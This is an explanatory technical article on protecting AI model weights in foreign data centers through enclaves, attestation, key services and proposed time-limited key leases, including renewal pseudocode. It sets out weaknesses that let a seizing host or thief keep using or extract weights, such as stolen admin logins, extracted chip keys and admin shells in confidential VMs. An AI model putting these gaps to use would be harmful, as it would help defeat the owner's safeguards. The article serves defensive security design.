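# Time-limited key leases and repeated attestation for AI model weights hosted abroad

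## Background: encrypted weights in a data center someone else controls

A key lease is a time-limited permission to decrypt an AI model. The model's developer keeps an encrypted copy on machines that belong to another company or state. A key service in the developer's home country lends those machines the decryption key for a set period, and renews the lease only while they keep proving which software they run. Vendors already sell a simpler arrangement, in which the service hands over the key once, when a machine starts. Leases are a proposed fix for a weakness in that arrangement.

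### Why readable weights end up on foreign machines

Model weights are the numbers that training produces. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, most of them weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who has the weights in readable form can run the model without the developer's help or any limits the developer places on its own service.

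Encryption protects the weights on disk and in transit, but not in use, because the chips answer a prompt by multiplying it through the weights, which requires their actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for models of this size. The weights therefore have to be held in memory unencrypted, and on an ordinary server, whoever runs the machine can read that memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list who could read it: the hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines), the host's operating system, another tenant, or a person with physical access.

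A developer could avoid all this by keeping the weights on machines it controls and selling access over the internet, but that doesn't suit many customers. The chipmaker NVIDIA maintains a template design for these customers, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, which it last updated in June 2026. According to its *Introduction*, customers want to process sensitive data on machines they control and to avoid metered pricing. Publishing the weights would meet both needs, but the weights would no longer be secret.

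Government policy also encourages developers to host weights abroad. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the blogger elsiejang1 describes a US vision of American cloud firms operating data centers with American chips in partner countries, and worries that local employees, data center operators or state actors could get at the weights. The blogger makes the good point that a thief needs to breach only the least secure site where a developer has placed a copy.

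Projects in the Gulf show how large such data centers could be. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with a 1-gigawatt data center as its first phase. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). OpenAI is a partner in the first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, and has since signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026). Saudi Arabia's state-backed Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war with Iran, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات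 الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business publication الاقتصادية.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the Abu Dhabi plan because of that war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer site. Officials were considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, chambers inside mountains. Iranian attacks in March had damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The first phase will probably go ahead at its current site, near an air base that houses US troops. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion, and G42, the Emirati company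 that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so a developer that distrusts the state can hardly trust the company with its weights. A network of sites also means more buildings that could come under someone else's control, each with its own guards and its own connection back to the developer. In the replies Reuters quoted, neither G42 nor OpenAI said anything about how the sites would protect model weights.

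### Enclaves and attestation

The technical defense against an untrusted host is the enclave, or trusted execution environment. This is a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that software cannot access. The host can start the enclave, send it data and shut it down, but if it dumps the enclave's memory, it gets ciphertext. Current server processors from Intel and AMD can protect an entire virtual machine this way, creating a "confidential VM".

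Protecting the processor alone is not enough for AI, because model weights are mostly used on graphics chips (GPUs). NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the enclave's protection to the GPU. It encrypts all traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same server. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs by running the same models with protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their throughput when serving a model, while badly configured ones lost 30 to 40 percent. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1 to 7.5 percent in the company's own benchmark of a newer chip, depending on load and prompt length. Slowdown is therefore no longer much of an argument against enclaves. But Asad and Grunseid left out the time that attestation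 takes, so their figures don't include the overhead of doing it repeatedly.

Attestation lets a remote party check what software an enclave has loaded. At startup, the hardware computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the firmware, the operating system and the program that serves the model. It signs these hashes with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The remote party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. Changing a single file produces a different hash. The processor and GPU each produce their own evidence, and in the design that Intel documents, separate services run by Intel and NVIDIA check it.

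An attestation identifies the chip and the software it loaded at launch, but not who has physical access to the machine. Some recent work, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys, adds evidence that the host is a particular registered machine in a secured data center. That evidence would expose a server that had been moved elsewhere, but it would help little if the server stayed in place and someone else took over guarding it.

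Enclaves are also not guaranteed to withstand physical attack, which is a greater concern abroad than in an ordinary cloud. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against a host's administrators and their normal tools, but excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, written for customers of a commercial enclave product, is more confident. It says a cold-boot attack, which involves freezing the memory chips to read them later, yields "nothing useful" because the contents are encrypted, but it still lists physical attacks among the remaining risks. A government that controls the building has unlimited physical access, so the most important adversary in this setting can attempt the attacks that NVIDIA excludes.

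### How an enclave gets its key

The enclave starts with no secrets. Its software image is normally not secret, and a key hidden in it would be easy to extract, so the key must come from outside after the enclave is running.

Most designs use envelope encryption, which involves two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapped data key can be stored next to the encrypted weights on the host's own disks, while the wrapping key stays inside the key service. The service does not have to handle terabytes of weights, because only the small data key is sent to it for unwrapping. The enclave then holds the unencrypted data key and no longer needs the wrapping key.

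NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper describe nearly the same exchange. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The model owner builds and signs the software image, encrypts the weights, and gives the key service a policy that lists the acceptable software, firmware and chip settings.
2. The host launches a confidential VM from that image, with its GPUs in confidential mode.
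3. The verifier, which checks evidence for the key service, sends a challenge: a fresh random number, or nonce.
4. A program in the enclave gathers signed evidence from the processor and the GPU and binds it to the nonce, so that nobody can pass off an old recording as new. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version the evidence also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated for this purpose.
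5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. Altered software, unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a GPU in the wrong mode each leads to refusal.
6. The key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it off. The host's network carries the message, but only the enclave can open it.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts to answer requests.

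NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a working version of this setup on Blackwell servers, in which software from the security company Fortanix handles attestation and key release. NVIDIA also names Dell and SpaceXAI as users who protect proprietary weights on customers' premises this way.

### Where the key service sits

The exchange is only as trustworthy as the service that answers in step 6. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it.

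The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the key management system of the cloud provider that runs the enclave, under the model owner's account. Such systems can often verify enclave attestations already. The owner must then trust both the provider and the security of its own account. In the paper's example, a thief with a stolen administrator login finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits one line of policy to grant himself access, and decrypts them without having to breach an enclave. If the provider is the suspected party, this choice defeats the purpose of the encryption, because the provider has physical and network access to the key system.

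The owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, in its home country or with a different provider, so that the host doesn't control the policy. The owner must then guard the keys and check attestations correctly itself, and a flaw in either could release the weights to an impostor. The key service also depends on a connection over an outside network.

Alternatively, the key service can run inside the enclave, where the key is generated and always stays, so no outside connection is needed. The owner then relies entirely on the enclave hardware. Some enclaves also lack persistent storage, and a service that keeps its keys in encrypted memory must never go down. Still, Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the research institute RAND, in its 2024 report on securing model weights, calls for keys isolated in enclaves at its two highest security levels, which effectively requires this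 placement.

Leases work only if the key service runs on the owner's own machine outside the host's territory. If it runs inside the enclave, a host that seizes the enclave also gets the key service. A developer who follows RAND's advice exactly therefore loses the ability to withhold a renewal. To use leases, the developer has to let a key cross a border. In the NVIDIA flow, the model provider loads its keys into an "on-prem" system, which could mean the provider's premises or the customer's.

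For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. Leases would also rule out this precaution, which suits one-time release, because the service would have to answer renewals around the clock.

### The machine that is already unlocked

NVIDIA's flow ends when the model begins to take requests, and so does the version for containers (a lighter way of packaging software) in its companion *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. Neither flow checks the machine again. NVIDIA's performance article calls the handshake "typically a one-time startup event" and counts this as an advantage, since attestation then adds no delay to individual requests.

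The design's acceptance tests also focus on startup. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the test for a key that the model provider has disabled requires decryption to fail "during boot or startup", so it does not cover a machine that booted last week. Another test requires the workload to shut itself out when the key service is down, but the required evidence includes the identifier of a key request, and a running enclave that already has its key makes no such request.

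Suppose the host state seizes the data center, and the developer hears of it and disables the key within minutes. Enclaves that start afterwards will be refused the data key, but those already running still have it and the readable weights in memory. They will keep working as long as somebody supplies power and cooling. The developer's problem after a seizure is that the host can leave the machines on, whereas NVIDIA's threat model discusses a hostile host's control of the power switch as a danger to availability, because the host might turn the machine off.

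If the hardware's protections hold, whoever has taken over the data center cannot copy the weights. They may still be able to use the model if they also control the gateway or the customer accounts from which the enclave accepts requests. They also have time to attempt the physical attacks that the design does not cover. They have good reason to avoid a restart, because the enclave's memory keys vanish at shutdown and starting it again requires a new key release from the home country.

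A lease is meant to put an end date on this period. Whether it can depends on how a running enclave renews its permission, how long each lease lasts, and what a lapse removes from a machine someone else controls.

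## What a key lease contains and what makes it expire

An encryption key is a number, commonly 256 bits long. Decryption depends on the key and the ciphertext, not the time, so a key that opens a file in March will still open it in December, even if the key's lease has ended. When a lease "expires", either the home key service stops releasing the key, or the program inside the enclave stops using the key and discards it.

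The refusal happens on the owner's machine, where the host can't interfere, but it doesn't affect an enclave that already has the key. Stopping that enclave requires code running on the host's own hardware, and the lease is a set of instructions for that code.

### Why the code would stop

The owner can rely on those instructions only because it chose the program that carries them out. The image the owner approves for key release includes the routine that compares the time with the expiry date and shuts the model down. If the host deletes the routine, the image's hash changes and the service does not release the key. To delete the routine after starting the approved image, the host would have to get past the memory protection. Expiry is therefore at most as secure as the enclave, because a host that can break into the enclave can skip the expiry check. By then, it could probably copy the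 weights too.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the benefit of a key service is that decrypting the weights requires authorization under the service's policy instead of knowledge of the key. This benefit ends once the service releases the key to the enclave. After that, the expiry routine in the enclave's program is the only part of the authorization still in force.

So the owner needs to be sure that the routine is there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the service provider builds the image, the model owner can't rule out a hidden function that reveals the weights. A hidden way around the expiry check would be just as hard to spot. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and compares the results, but somebody still has to read the source. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September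 2026), Imran Siddique of the confidential computing company OPAQUE points out that a measurement identifies the expected software without showing that it is safe. A program that can export the weights will still pass attestation if the owner has approved it.

### The fields of a lease

Existing designs for releasing model keys and for licensing video each contain some of the fields that a lease needs. Put together, they look like this:

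| Field | Content | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | A hash of the encrypted weights and an identifier for their data key | An enclave could use permission for an old model to run a newer one |
| Enclave identity | A public key that this particular enclave generated | The host could pass one enclave's renewals to another |
| Approved measurements | Hashes of the acceptable software and firmware, and the required chip settings | A program with no expiry check could obtain the key |
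| Issue and expiry times | The start and end of the permission | With no end, nothing lapses; with no start, the host could set the clock back to any earlier date |
| Renewal interval | When the enclave first tries to renew, and how often it repeats a failed attempt | The enclave might ask only at the last moment, when one lost message would stop the model |
| Grace rule | How long limited use may continue after expiry | A programmer's default would decide what happens in an outage |
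| Action on lapse | What the enclave must stop and what it must wipe | The enclave might refuse to reload the model but keep answering from the loaded copy |
| Signatures | Those of the owner and the key service | The host, which carries the message, could write in a later date |

A lease has to identify the model as well as the software, because software measurements may not show which model is loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic enclave program that can load many different models, so that the owner rarely has to change it. The measurements of such a program are the same whether it loads a small old model or the developer's best one. Encryption can help tie the lease to the right file. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, uses authenticated encryption to protect the integrity of model weights. Decryption then fails if anyone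 has altered the ciphertext. The owner can also attach a label, such as the model's name and version, and decryption fails if anyone swaps it.

The enclave's identity matters most when a developer has several sites. Suppose ten data centers in one country run the same approved image, and someone takes over one of them. The developer stops renewing the lease there but keeps renewing the other nine. If a renewal specifies only the model and the software, the host can copy one from another site and give it to the enclave the developer meant to cut off. A renewal tied to one enclave's public key won't work for any other enclave. Naming the public key doesn't stop the host from replaying an old renewal to the same enclave, so the renewal exchange has to prevent that.

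The idea of including an issue time in a key lease comes from video protection. *License and Policies*, part of Microsoft's PlayReady documentation, strongly recommends a start date in every license that has an end date, because this hampers anyone who turns the clock back. The protection is only partial, since a host that controls the clock could still stop it at a time between the two dates.

PlayReady also marks some license rules "Must Understand", and a player that doesn't recognize a marked rule may not use the license at all. Without such a mark in a key lease, an enclave with older software could ignore a new restriction it doesn't recognize and keep running. The lease's expiry date, grace rule and action on lapse all need this mark.

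The service must also record the leases it grants. In NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the log of each key-release decision includes the workload's identity, the hash of its image, the policy version, the time and the reason for any failure. Adding the expiry time would let the owner see, on the day of a takeover, which enclaves still hold a valid lease and when the last one will expire.

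### New keys do not lock out an old enclave

A developer that no longer trusts a host might try changing the keys instead. The host's disks hold $E_D(W)$, the weights $W$ encrypted with a data key $D$, and $E_K(D)$, the data key wrapped with a wrapping key $K$. A running enclave holds $D$ and $W$ in protected memory.

If the owner changes the wrapping key to $K'$, the stored copy of the data key becomes $E_{K'}(D)$. The data key is still $D$, so nothing changes for an enclave that already has $D$.

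Encrypting the weights again with a new data key $D'$ does not end the enclave's access to them. The owner can upload $E_{D'}(W)$ and ask the host to delete the old file, but the host owns the disks and can keep $E_D(W)$, or may have copied it elsewhere long ago. The enclave still holds $D$, which decrypts the old file. It also has $W$ in memory, so it can keep serving without the file or the key.

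New keys still help against machines that have not started. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the model provider to register the new file after changing keys and to retire the old key under its own policy. The service then stops releasing $D$. If the owner also destroys every copy of $K$, nobody can unwrap the old data key from the host's disks. When the developer finishes a better model, it can encrypt it with a key that the lost enclave never had. But the owner still depends on the enclave to discard $D$ and $W$ for the version already in memory.

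### Enforcement at loading, during service and at each read

Code in the enclave or the key service can check a lease when the enclave loads the weights, continuously while it serves the model, or every time it reads a portion of the weights.

Checking only when the model loads requires little beyond what vendors already sell. The key service adds an end date to its release policy, and an enclave that starts after that date gets no key. NVIDIA's key-release flow already makes its only check at loading. This might be enough with a cooperative host, because crashes and updates make servers reload the model from time to time. NVIDIA's rules let operators restart or replace a failed workload but give them no keys, so every recovery has to go through the key service again.

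A hostile host would avoid restarts and would have to keep the machines running on their existing software. NVIDIA lists firmware, host kernel and driver updates among the changes that alter attestation evidence, and the service withholds production keys until the owner has approved the new measurements. Whoever seizes the site would lose the model at the first serious crash or power failure. This could happen tomorrow or in a year, so a check at loading doesn't give the owner an end date.

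In principle, continuous enforcement stops a running model when its lease runs out. It needs a watchdog, a routine inside the measured image that tracks the lease and enforces its expiry. The watchdog needs a clock that the host can't easily falsify and a route to the key service. If the watchdog runs separately and has to shut the server down, a watchdog crash leaves the model running indefinitely. It is safer for the serving program to check for a valid lease before each batch of requests and refuse to answer without one, so that a fault in the watchdog stops the model.

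The watchdog's cleanup also has to cover every place where readable data might be. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* lets a policy permit weights in encrypted storage inside the confidential virtual machine, and calls for temporary readable files to be cleaned up at shutdown. The enclave can keep running after a lease lapses, so a lease needs its own cleanup or has to end by shutting the enclave down.

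Enforcing the lease at each read would mean keeping the weights encrypted even in the enclave's memory. The program would decrypt each portion just before the chip multiplies it, then discard the readable copy. When the lease lapsed, the enclave would only have to wipe a 32-byte key and the small portion in use, rather than a terabyte of readable weights. Decryption would have to keep up with a model that reads much of its weights to produce each fragment of a word, and the main objection to this approach is the resources that speed would take. The key still wouldn't expire by itself, because the program holds it between reads and must contain an instruction to drop it. Even an enclave that fetched the key from home for every read would have to discard it each time.

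Modelwrap, a tool from the confidential computing company Tinfoil, checks model weights each time they are read (Tinfoil, 2026). It addresses a different problem, ensuring that an enclave uses the weights its operator promised. Modelwrap uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each block of a file, then hashes the hashes together until a single root hash represents the whole file. The enclave's attestation covers both the root hash and the kernel code that checks every block it reads against that root. If somebody changes a block, the read fails. Attestation still happens only at startup, but it shows the remote party that the system cannot read the wrong bytes later.

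A developer could put a lease check in the same spot and refuse reads after expiry. However, Modelwrap's check applies to reads from a file system. Once the weights are in the graphics chip's memory, the chip multiplies them repeatedly without going through the kernel's file-reading code. For any model that fits in the chips' memory, the lease would therefore be checked only at loading. Enforcing the lease at each use requires a check between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units.

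### Video licenses, an older use of expiring keys

Streaming companies face a related problem. They send an encrypted film and then its key to the viewer's machine, and want the viewer to lose access when the rental or subscription ends. The best-known systems for this are Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay.

A PlayReady license contains the key used to encrypt a film, together with rules for using it. Microsoft gives the example of a subscriber who pays on the 15th of each month and starts a film on November 2, 2017. The server sends a license that expires at midnight at the end of November 15. After the next payment, it sends another license that expires one month later, but the film and its key stay the same.

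The player alone enforces a PlayReady license's expiry. Microsoft's compliance rules require it to have a trusted clock, check that the clock has been set, find the expiry rule in the license, compare the expiry date with the current time, and refuse to use the license if the date has passed. The server can also require a minimum security level, and the player's certificate gives its level as 150, 2000 or 3000. Attestation gives a model owner finer control, because the owner can approve one exact program instead of a class of devices.

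According to documentation from Axinom, a video licensing vendor, the systems handle renewal during playback differently. Widevine's software on the viewer's device renews licenses automatically. With FairPlay, the player's developer has to write code to trigger renewal. PlayReady has no built-in renewal, so the player has to keep opening new sessions and requesting short licenses. In Axinom's sample settings, Widevine tries to renew after 180 seconds and allows 20 more for recovery, while PlayReady and FairPlay licenses last 200 seconds and the player can request the next one after 180.

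Axinom notes that Apple's FairPlay does not enforce license expiry in real time in Safari on macOS, so the player's own code has to stop the film. Without that code, a film already playing continues after its license expires. An AI enclave that checks its lease only at startup can likewise keep running the model after the lease expires.

Widevine's settings are closer to a key lease. Microsoft's *Media Services v3 with Widevine license template overview* lists separate fields for the license's duration, the delay before the first renewal, the interval between retries and the length of the recovery period. The sample in Axinom's *license configuration* sets the duration to one hour. It leaves renewal off, but with renewal on, the player would first request it after five minutes and, if that failed, retry every ten seconds for up to a minute.

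The recovery period is meant to cover faults at the license server. According to the Widevine documentation from VideoKit, a video platform, a value of 0 makes this period unlimited, so a film would keep playing for as long as renewal failed. A film company might reasonably accept that to avoid annoying its customers, but in a key lease it would let the host keep the model indefinitely by blocking the connection home. A lease format should treat a zero or missing grace period as no grace period.

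Withholding a key also works better for video than for model weights. A player decrypts a film in small pieces and rarely needs a scene it has already shown, so it can't play the rest without the key. An AI enclave typically decrypts the weights once and uses the decrypted copy for every later answer, so it can keep running the model after the lease expires. Enforcing the lease therefore requires the enclave to destroy that copy.

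### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) applies renewable permission to model weights. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that "WCM protects the model from the customer." The company released it in September 2026 as an open specification for developers to try, with a Python software kit and a public test suite. The specification has not reached version 1.0.

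The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements of the serving software and the evidence that the platform must supply. It must be signed by both the builder, the company that made the model, and the custodian, which runs the service that releases the key. Someone who steals only the custodian's signing key therefore cannot approve a new program. The key service also keeps its own record of which manifest it accepts, so a requester can't substitute a different signed manifest.

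Key leases help protect weights hosted abroad only if the custodian is the developer or someone else beyond the host government's reach. WCM was designed for customers who run a model on their own infrastructure, perhaps in a national cloud. If the custodian is a local cloud company under the same government as the data center, a state that takes over the site may be able to renew its own permission.

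WCM releases the key in much the same way as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, but its rules also require the enclave to renew its authorization within an interval that the deployment configures. If the enclave fails to renew, it must stop serving and wipe the key it holds. This makes WCM a design for continuous enforcement. Siddique leaves the link to the serving program and the choice of a suitable time source to the teams that deploy WCM.

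The Agentic AI Foundation article reports a small demonstration with version 0.28.2 of the software kit. The program created a manifest, signed it as builder and as custodian, and requested the key twice. The service released the key for the approved measurement but refused it for a measurement that stood for modified software, reporting that this measurement was not on the accepted list. The same setup passed all 91 cases of the conformance suite, which cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody while the model is running, and the lineage of models derived from the original. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, lists 32 cases at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth.

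These tests show that the program makes the right decision when it receives the right input, but they don't involve an enclave. The public demonstration runs the key service and the workload in a single ordinary Python process, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. The conformance suite uses made-up certificates in place of the chipmakers' and doesn't check the cryptographic evidence from graphics chips. The suite is also OPAQUE's test of its own software, and Siddique says it is not an independent certification.

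The most important gap for leases is confirming that the key has been wiped. A Python program can change its status from "authorized" to "lapsed" and pass a test while the key remains in memory. Siddique concedes that this status change cannot prove that a production system has cleared its memory.

OPAQUE says it has also run the release exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip and AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This supports the claim that an attested machine can receive its key under WCM. The company also says that two independent builds of the software kit matched across 5,948 files, which helps an owner check that the program it approved is the one that runs. Neither result shows what happens when a renewal fails on a machine with a large model in memory.

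Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's signing key. An attacker with such a key could pose as an approved enclave and receive the data key on an ordinary computer. That computer would have no routine to enforce the lease's expiry, so the owner's refusal to renew would have no effect.

### A key service that is offline by default

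Constant renewal also creates a risk at home, because it keeps the service that guards the keys connected to the network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the service offline by default, which they call "controlled availability", so that a thief who has found a way to request the key has only short periods in which to try. A person or an automatic process can connect the service when an enclave needs it. They also recommend logging every use of the service to decrypt weights, wherever the service is located, so that the owner can trace illicit requests.

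The precaution still works with a lease that is checked only when the model loads. If the lease is enforced continuously, one compromise would be to bring the service online at scheduled times, but then no lease could be shorter than the interval between them. An outage during one scheduled period could stop the model unless the lease lasted through the next.

A better compromise may be to split the service in two. An enclave that already holds the data key needs only a signed message with a later expiry date to extend its lease. One machine could stay online to check attestations and sign these messages, while the wrapping key stayed on a second machine that is normally offline. Somebody who broke into the online machine could extend existing leases, but could not obtain the data key from it or unlock a new enclave. The drawback is that an enclave that restarts overnight has to wait until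 someone connects the second machine.

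## The renewal exchange: how a running enclave proves itself again

The online machine in that split service repeatedly decides whether to sign a later expiry date for an enclave that already holds the data key. Published designs describe the first key release in detail but mostly only outline renewal. *Ephemeral Compute Attestation (ECA)* (Ritz, 2025), an experimental proposal for giving new cloud machines an identity, sketches "re-attestation" of long-running machines in two paragraphs and leaves the protocol to a future document. The exchange below adapts the first key release to an enclave that is already running.

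### One renewal, message by message

Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* describes the first key release in Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in enclaves. The enclave starts the exchange by sending a request. A renewal can start the same way and end with the enclave receiving a new expiry date instead of the key.

The enclave first sends the service a request containing the lease's identifier and a random number it has just generated. The service must repeat this number in its signed answer. Otherwise, a host that had turned back the enclave's clock could reuse an old extension.

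The service replies with the challenge, a random number (nonce) that it will accept only once and only within, say, 60 seconds. As in the first release, the nonce keeps old evidence from passing as new. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a similar step for devices that request certificates. In its *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), the device first asks for a nonce for the type of evidence it is about to send.

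The enclave then creates a temporary key pair, the transport key. It hashes together the challenge, its own random number, the lease identifier, its long-term public key and the public half of the transport key. Enclave hardware lets the program inside add a short value to a report before the processor signs it. The enclave adds this hash, so the signature covers all five inputs to the hash.

Each GPU has to supply a report too. On NVIDIA's recent chips, a program in the confidential VM sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with a key it generated at boot (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). For a lease, that nonce should depend on the home service's challenge, because if the VM picked it freely, the home service couldn't determine on its own how old the GPU's report was.

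The transport key matters when the answer contains a secret. A plain extension contains none, but the service may send one with it, such as the key for an updated model. Because the evidence covers the transport key, the host can't attach its own key to genuine evidence and read the answer.

When the evidence arrives, the service looks up the challenge and deletes it so that nobody can use it again. It verifies the signatures and measurements again, as it did for the first release, checks whether the manufacturers have revoked any certificates, and compares the enclave's public key with the one on record for this lease. For the GPU, Schambach and colleagues' verifier gets the certificate status and reference measurements from NVIDIA's online services.

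Trustee, the open-source key service that NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes, splits this work among three programs. One communicates with enclaves and releases secrets, another checks the evidence, and the third stores the approved measurements. By default, Trustee denies requests without valid evidence. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* likewise calls for a system to "fail closed" if the evidence, reference values or policy do not match. The same rule should apply to renewals, so that a doubtful result never extends a lease.

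If everything matches, the service signs an extension with the new expiry date, and the enclave stores it. If the owner has decided to end the lease, the service signs an order to stop at once. The host relays that order and can drop it, so the owner can rely only on the lease ending at the old expiry date.

In pseudocode, the enclave's side looks like this:

```
ENCLAVE
repeat:
    wait renewal_interval x random(0.9 to 1.1)
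    pause = 10 s
    until the lease is extended:
        if lease and grace period are over: stop serving, wipe, exit
        n = new random number
        c = request_challenge(lease_id, n)
        if c arrived:
            t = new transport key pair
            h = hash(c, n, lease_id, enclave_public_key, t.public)
            evidence = cpu_report(h) and gpu_report(h) for each GPU
            answer = send(evidence, t.public)
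            if answer has a valid signature and contains n:
                if STOP:   stop serving, wipe, exit
                if EXTEND: expiry = answer.expiry; leave this loop
        wait pause x random(0.5 to 1.5)
        pause = min(2 x pause, 120 s)
```

And the service's side:

```
HOME KEY SERVICE
on request (lease_id, n):
    c = new random number
    store c with lease_id, n and the time
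    send c

on evidence:
    look up c and delete it
    if c is unknown or older than 60 s: ignore the message
    if the owner has ended the lease: send signed STOP with n
    else if any signature, certificate, measurement or key is wrong:
        log the reason, alert the owner, send no extension
    else:
        expiry = now + lease_length
        record expiry
        send signed EXTEND with lease_id, enclave_public_key, n, expiry
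```

The numbers are only examples. The random factors keep enclaves that started at the same time from all renewing at once, and they also spread out retries after a shared failure. The loop treats an unsigned error message as a lost message, because anyone on the network could have sent it. The serving program checks the expiry date itself, separately from this loop.

When a check fails, the enclave receives no reply instead of a stop order, because the cause may be harmless, such as an approved firmware update that somebody forgot to add to the list. The enclave keeps working until its current lease runs out, which gives the owner time to investigate the alert.

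### Challenges, timestamps and epoch markers

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, RFC 9334, lists three ways to show that evidence is fresh: synchronized clocks, nonces and epoch IDs. The exchange above uses a nonce, which NVIDIA also requires for the first key release. Using a nonce adds a round trip, and the service has to remember each challenge for a minute, but the enclave doesn't need a correct clock to show that its evidence is fresh.

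With timestamps, the enclave writes the current time into its evidence and sends it unprompted. This saves the round trip but only works if the enclave's clock is right. A host that could move the clock forward might collect a month of reports in advance, one for every ten minutes, then take the machine apart while the service kept receiving renewals on schedule.

With epoch IDs, the service broadcasts a new random marker at intervals, perhaps once a minute, and every enclave includes the latest marker in its evidence. Each broadcast replaces thousands of individual challenges, and the enclave needs no clock. A host that withholds a marker only makes its own evidence look old, but it can reuse a report until the marker changes. If the service also accepts the previous marker, to allow for messages in transit, it will accept evidence up to two minutes old when markers change every minute.

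Two minutes hardly matter for a lease that lasts hours, so epoch markers would be good enough if challenges overloaded the service. But challenges wouldn't overload it at the loads worked out below, and a single-use challenge gives the host less room for manipulation.

### What a successful renewal proves

Newly signed evidence can contain old claims. In *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation*, an earlier version of the IETF's certificate draft, Tschofenig (2026) states that the nonce shows the device generated the evidence for this exchange, but that the device need not have collected the other claims again. A bootloader's measurement, for example, normally changes only when somebody updates the bootloader.

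Red Hat explains that in Confidential Containers, the hardware measures an enclave's basic software when that software is loaded. An enclave that started in January will therefore send the same hashes in June, with a new signature. Repeating the attestation mainly shows that the same enclave is still running, that it can contact its home server, and that nothing about it is on a revocation list.

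The revocation check lets the owner respond to security flaws discovered after an enclave has started. If researchers publish a flaw in one version of a processor's firmware, the owner can remove that version from the approved list without sending anyone to the data center. Every enclave still running that version then loses its permission when its current lease ends. With one-time key release, the owner could only stop enclaves with the flawed version from starting again.

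A renewal doesn't show that the software is still behaving as it did at launch. An attacker who exploits a bug in the serving program can change the memory of a running machine without changing its launch hashes. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a bug. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many data centers use to manage containers, can open a command shell inside a running confidential VM and effectively become its most privileged user.

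To fix this, they measure the application separately, using a module in the VM's kernel, and release the secrets to the application instead of the whole VM. They also disable the functions that would let an administrator dump the application's memory.

Under Ritz's sketch, each renewal would also include new hashes of important programs and configuration files. This would catch a file altered since launch. But software inside the machine would presumably compute those hashes, and an attacker who controlled the kernel could report the old ones.

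Confidential Containers leaves container images out of what the hardware measures at launch, because hashing several gigabytes would slow startup. It relies on signatures or encryption to protect them instead. The evidence in a renewal would therefore not directly cover an expiry check placed in such a container. The owner has to either put the check in the measured part of the system or make sure that the measured part will load only the approved container.

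A renewal also doesn't show who controls the building. If soldiers took over a data center, left the machines and network alone, and told the staff to carry on, the chips, software, certificates and connection would be unchanged. The service would therefore keep extending the lease until somebody told the owner. A lease limits how long the enclave can run after the owner decides to stop it or the connection fails, but it doesn't limit how long the enclave runs before the owner finds out about the takeover, which could be days or weeks.

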